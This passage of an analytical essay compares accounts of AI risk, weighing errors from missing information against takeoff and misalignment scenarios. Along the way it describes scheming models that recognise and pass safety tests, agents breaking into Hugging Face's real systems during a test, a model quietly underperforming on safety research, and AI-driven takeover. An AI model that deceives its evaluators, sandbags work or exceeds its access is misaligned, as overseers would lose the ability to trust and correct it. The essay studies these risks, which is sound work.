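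The most worrying such action is building a more capable successor. An AI doing this research might be wrongly confident that the next model will share its goals. The takeoff would then begin with an ordinary error about a hidden fact, and the human developers approving the project could make the same error. Under the threshold rule, if losing control would be 10,000 times as bad as a successful launch would be good, the developers should be more than 99.99% sure of the model's goals before launching it, and no existing test can provide close to that much certainty.

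Kendiukhov is more worried about incompetent people. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes AI systems only slightly better than humans in the relevant fields, which a well-run civilisation would catch and contain. In practice, though, a government might order a company to switch off its safety measures, or a company might skip an alignment method because it adds 2% to costs. People who find a misaligned system exciting or profitable might openly help it.

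Two of the post's examples of present carelessness look like information failures. One is Yue's inbox. In the other, a programming error at OpenAI reversed a training signal, so a model learned to produce the sexually explicit text it was supposed to avoid. Staff were asleep and noticed only when the training run had finished.

Kendiukhov does not offer this as an alternative to takeoff, and expects stronger systems to be deadly if humanity survives the weaker ones. A reader of the post objected that disasters without self-improvement seem much less likely to kill everyone. They might instead wreck the chip factories or research laboratories that AI depends on, which would leave survivors and slow further AI progress. That seems a fair criticism of the scenarios as routes to extinction, but a disaster on that scale would still be far worse than any of the cases so far.

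### Where the accounts disagree

| | Imperfect-information argument | Takeoff accounts | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Systems or their users act on missing, stale or hidden facts | A system pursues goals that nobody intended | People and organisations deploy AI carelessly or for selfish ends |
| Effect of more capability | Fewer errors per task, but longer tasks and more authority | More danger until someone solves alignment | Little extra danger unless people also hand over power |
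| Warning signs | Frequent small errors and near misses | Perhaps few, since a capable system could hide its goals | Failures in less important jobs |
| Recoverability | Often good, except for deaths and irreversible actions | None after a takeover | Good if institutions are resilient |
| Largest plausible scale | A war that begins with false information | Human extinction | Serious harm across society, with accidents mostly local |
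| Policy | Better records, independent checks, limited authority | Slow or stop the most advanced development | Resilience and rules for each industry |

Warning signs are the most awkward part of the comparison for takeoff accounts. Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a new model has hidden goals. An honest model passes their tests 95% of the time, while a scheming one recognises the tests and passes 99% of the time. After a pass, the chance of hidden goals is about 21%, so the inspectors have learned almost nothing. A critic can reasonably complain that a theory is hard to refute if it predicts good behaviour from both safe and dangerous models.

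Developers need tests that scheming models can't pass so easily. Narayanan and Kapoor note that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which nobody can do with a human liar. If such a test caught half of scheming models and honest ones passed as often as before, a pass would lower the chance of hidden goals from 20% to about 12%. The two sides disagree about whether these methods will keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, while Bostrom's argument implies that detection gets harder just as it becomes most important.

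### Errors are local and get corrected

A defender of takeoff accounts may accept all the cases in earlier sections and still consider them minor. The robotaxi injured one woman, the deleted databases were mostly recovered, and the deaths at Minab were a tiny fraction of those an uncontrolled superintelligence could cause.

A thousand strikes like Minab every year would kill about 150,000 people. A one in 50,000 annual chance of human extinction has a slightly higher expected death toll, even without counting future generations. So anyone who thinks takeoff carries a larger annual risk of extinction than that will rank it above a thousand such strikes a year in expected deaths.

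Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation and call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because its true chance may turn out to be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path was already set, and further measurements removed the uncertainty about it. Nuclear war is different, since no amount of observation today would settle whether one will happen.

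The distinction is useful, but it doesn't make a speculative risk safe to ignore. The astronomers kept observing even though the 2% chance might really have been zero. An observation that could settle whether a risk is real has a high value of information, so a risk being speculative is a reason to study it quickly and to delay irreversible steps until the results are in.

The objection that these errors are local leaves out errors that spread. Thousands of copies of one model can share a fault, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 could each have contributed to a nuclear war. Such a war would probably leave survivors, so the harm from acting on imperfect information still can't match extinction in scale, but it can be far too large to call local.

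### Better models make fewer errors

If the trend in general-knowledge tests continues, models will become less likely to state falsehoods. In takeoff accounts, however, misalignment becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. On this argument, people should work on misalignment, because progress will solve the problem of falsehoods.

That overstates how much ability helps. A more capable agent still can't deduce a fact that none of its evidence points to, and owners give better agents more to do. But the objection is partly right over the long run. Developers can measure an error rate, customers dislike errors, and a company that reduces them can sell more. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model's goals are right, and customers may not notice wrong goals until they cause harm.

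Anthropic's revised diagnosis of the Mythos 5 break-in suggests that a capable AI won't necessarily use evidence honestly, which is a more serious problem for the imperfect-information argument.

### A system that knows everything could still want the wrong thing

If the thermostat agent's only goal were a low heating bill, it would switch off the heating even if it had information about the father, and more information would only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

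The imperfect-information argument is useful only if it is limited to cases where the acting system or its users lacked facts and the goals were otherwise acceptable. Developers who didn't know what the agent wanted also lacked a fact, but counting such cases stretches the definition. Nearly every disaster involves somebody who didn't know something, so if the definition covered them all, we would learn nothing about AI from the argument.

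Two incidents at OpenAI fit the takeoff accounts better. During a test in July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) names this incident as one trigger for the public alarm over AI safety that September. In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone.

A missing or outdated fact does not seem to have been the main cause of either incident. The second is also uncomfortably similar to the sabotage in *AI 2027*, although a model can hold back work without any plan to take over. It is encouraging that both incidents were discovered, but there may be others that nobody has found.

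An agent can also do harm without having a wrong goal, as the one in the original story did. Alignment and missing information therefore need separate solutions, and neither problem is simply part of the other.

### Whether "near-term" still separates the accounts

For years, people could contrast the actual harms of deployed AI with the distant possibility of superintelligence. Several forecasters now expect superintelligence before the next American presidential election or soon after.

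Much of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons. METR gives models tasks that people have also attempted, rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take an expert ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. If that continued, the horizon would reach about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) by late 2027 and more than a working year by late 2028.

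The estimates are noisy. METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 66, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Even so, Cotra concluded that her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year was already much too low.

A long horizon also doesn't show that a model is safe to leave alone. A model that succeeds at half of its week-long tasks could fail the rest by stopping to ask for help or by emptying a database, and its score would be the same. In their joint statement, the two camps similarly predicted that AI could soon match experts on most benchmarks and still, in 2029, sometimes fail badly at booking a flight to Paris. They also thought AI might still be unfit for work that demands very high reliability. A takeoff driven by AI systems doing research, with excellent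 average results but occasional dreadful mistakes, would combine the dangers of both accounts.

Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic abilities to learn on the job, which makes them less productive.

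Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) presents both sides. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects misaligned systems to be in control soon afterwards unless companies slow down substantially. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) recounts that Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

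Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared, and 2030 by the time of the joint statement seven months later. A year after that, he expected superintelligence in 2027. It is sensible to change a forecast when evidence arrives, but shifts of two or three years in either direction show how little anyone can rely on a particular date.

If "near-term" means the next few years, though, even the lower estimates are a problem for the strong version of the imperfect-information argument. Erdil, the sceptic in the debate, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion in that time at roughly one in five, so timing no longer separates the accounts very well.

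Harm from systems of roughly present ability is near-term in the sense that it needs no further breakthrough, and people can already study it in logs, court records and crash reports. Takeoff accounts depend on further steps, each of which could fail: the feedback loop of AI improving AI has to speed up, the resulting system has to have harmful goals, and it has to overcome whatever people do to restrain it. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the first step, but they also differ over how much we can infer about much stronger models from the fairly good behaviour of current ones.

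### Which policies suit both accounts

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its plan would slow research, make laboratories disclose more, and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would agree to ban runaway self-improvement, and each would verify that the other was complying. Amodei opposes a general pause. In a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", he proposed that governments be able to block risky training, and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

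Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some defences against superintelligence would make ordinary risks worse. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies or governments might help to contain a dangerous system, but it would give them enormous power and leave everyone dependent on the same models. Sharing AI widely would help more people to defend themselves, but it might also release a system that nobody could recall. They don't believe that a compromise between the two would work.

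A fair amount of policy avoids this conflict. The joint statement expresses shared support for independent audits, whistleblower protection and quicker public reporting of safety incidents. It also expresses agreement that current AI systems should not run critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres by themselves, and that rapid AI improvement kept secret by a company would be dangerous. The measures it supports would have helped with many of the errors described in earlier sections, and would give people some warning of a takeoff.

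The accounts conflict more directly over how much data an AI system should have access to. A system that lacks the decisive fact seems to need access to more data, such as emails, phone calls or location. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, and could judge better with much more information about the user. But wider access violates the principle of least privilege and gives a misaligned or hijacked system more to exploit.

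Letting the system ask questions avoids some of this trade-off. The thermostat agent would have learned as much from sending the daughter one message as from having access to the family's phone calls.
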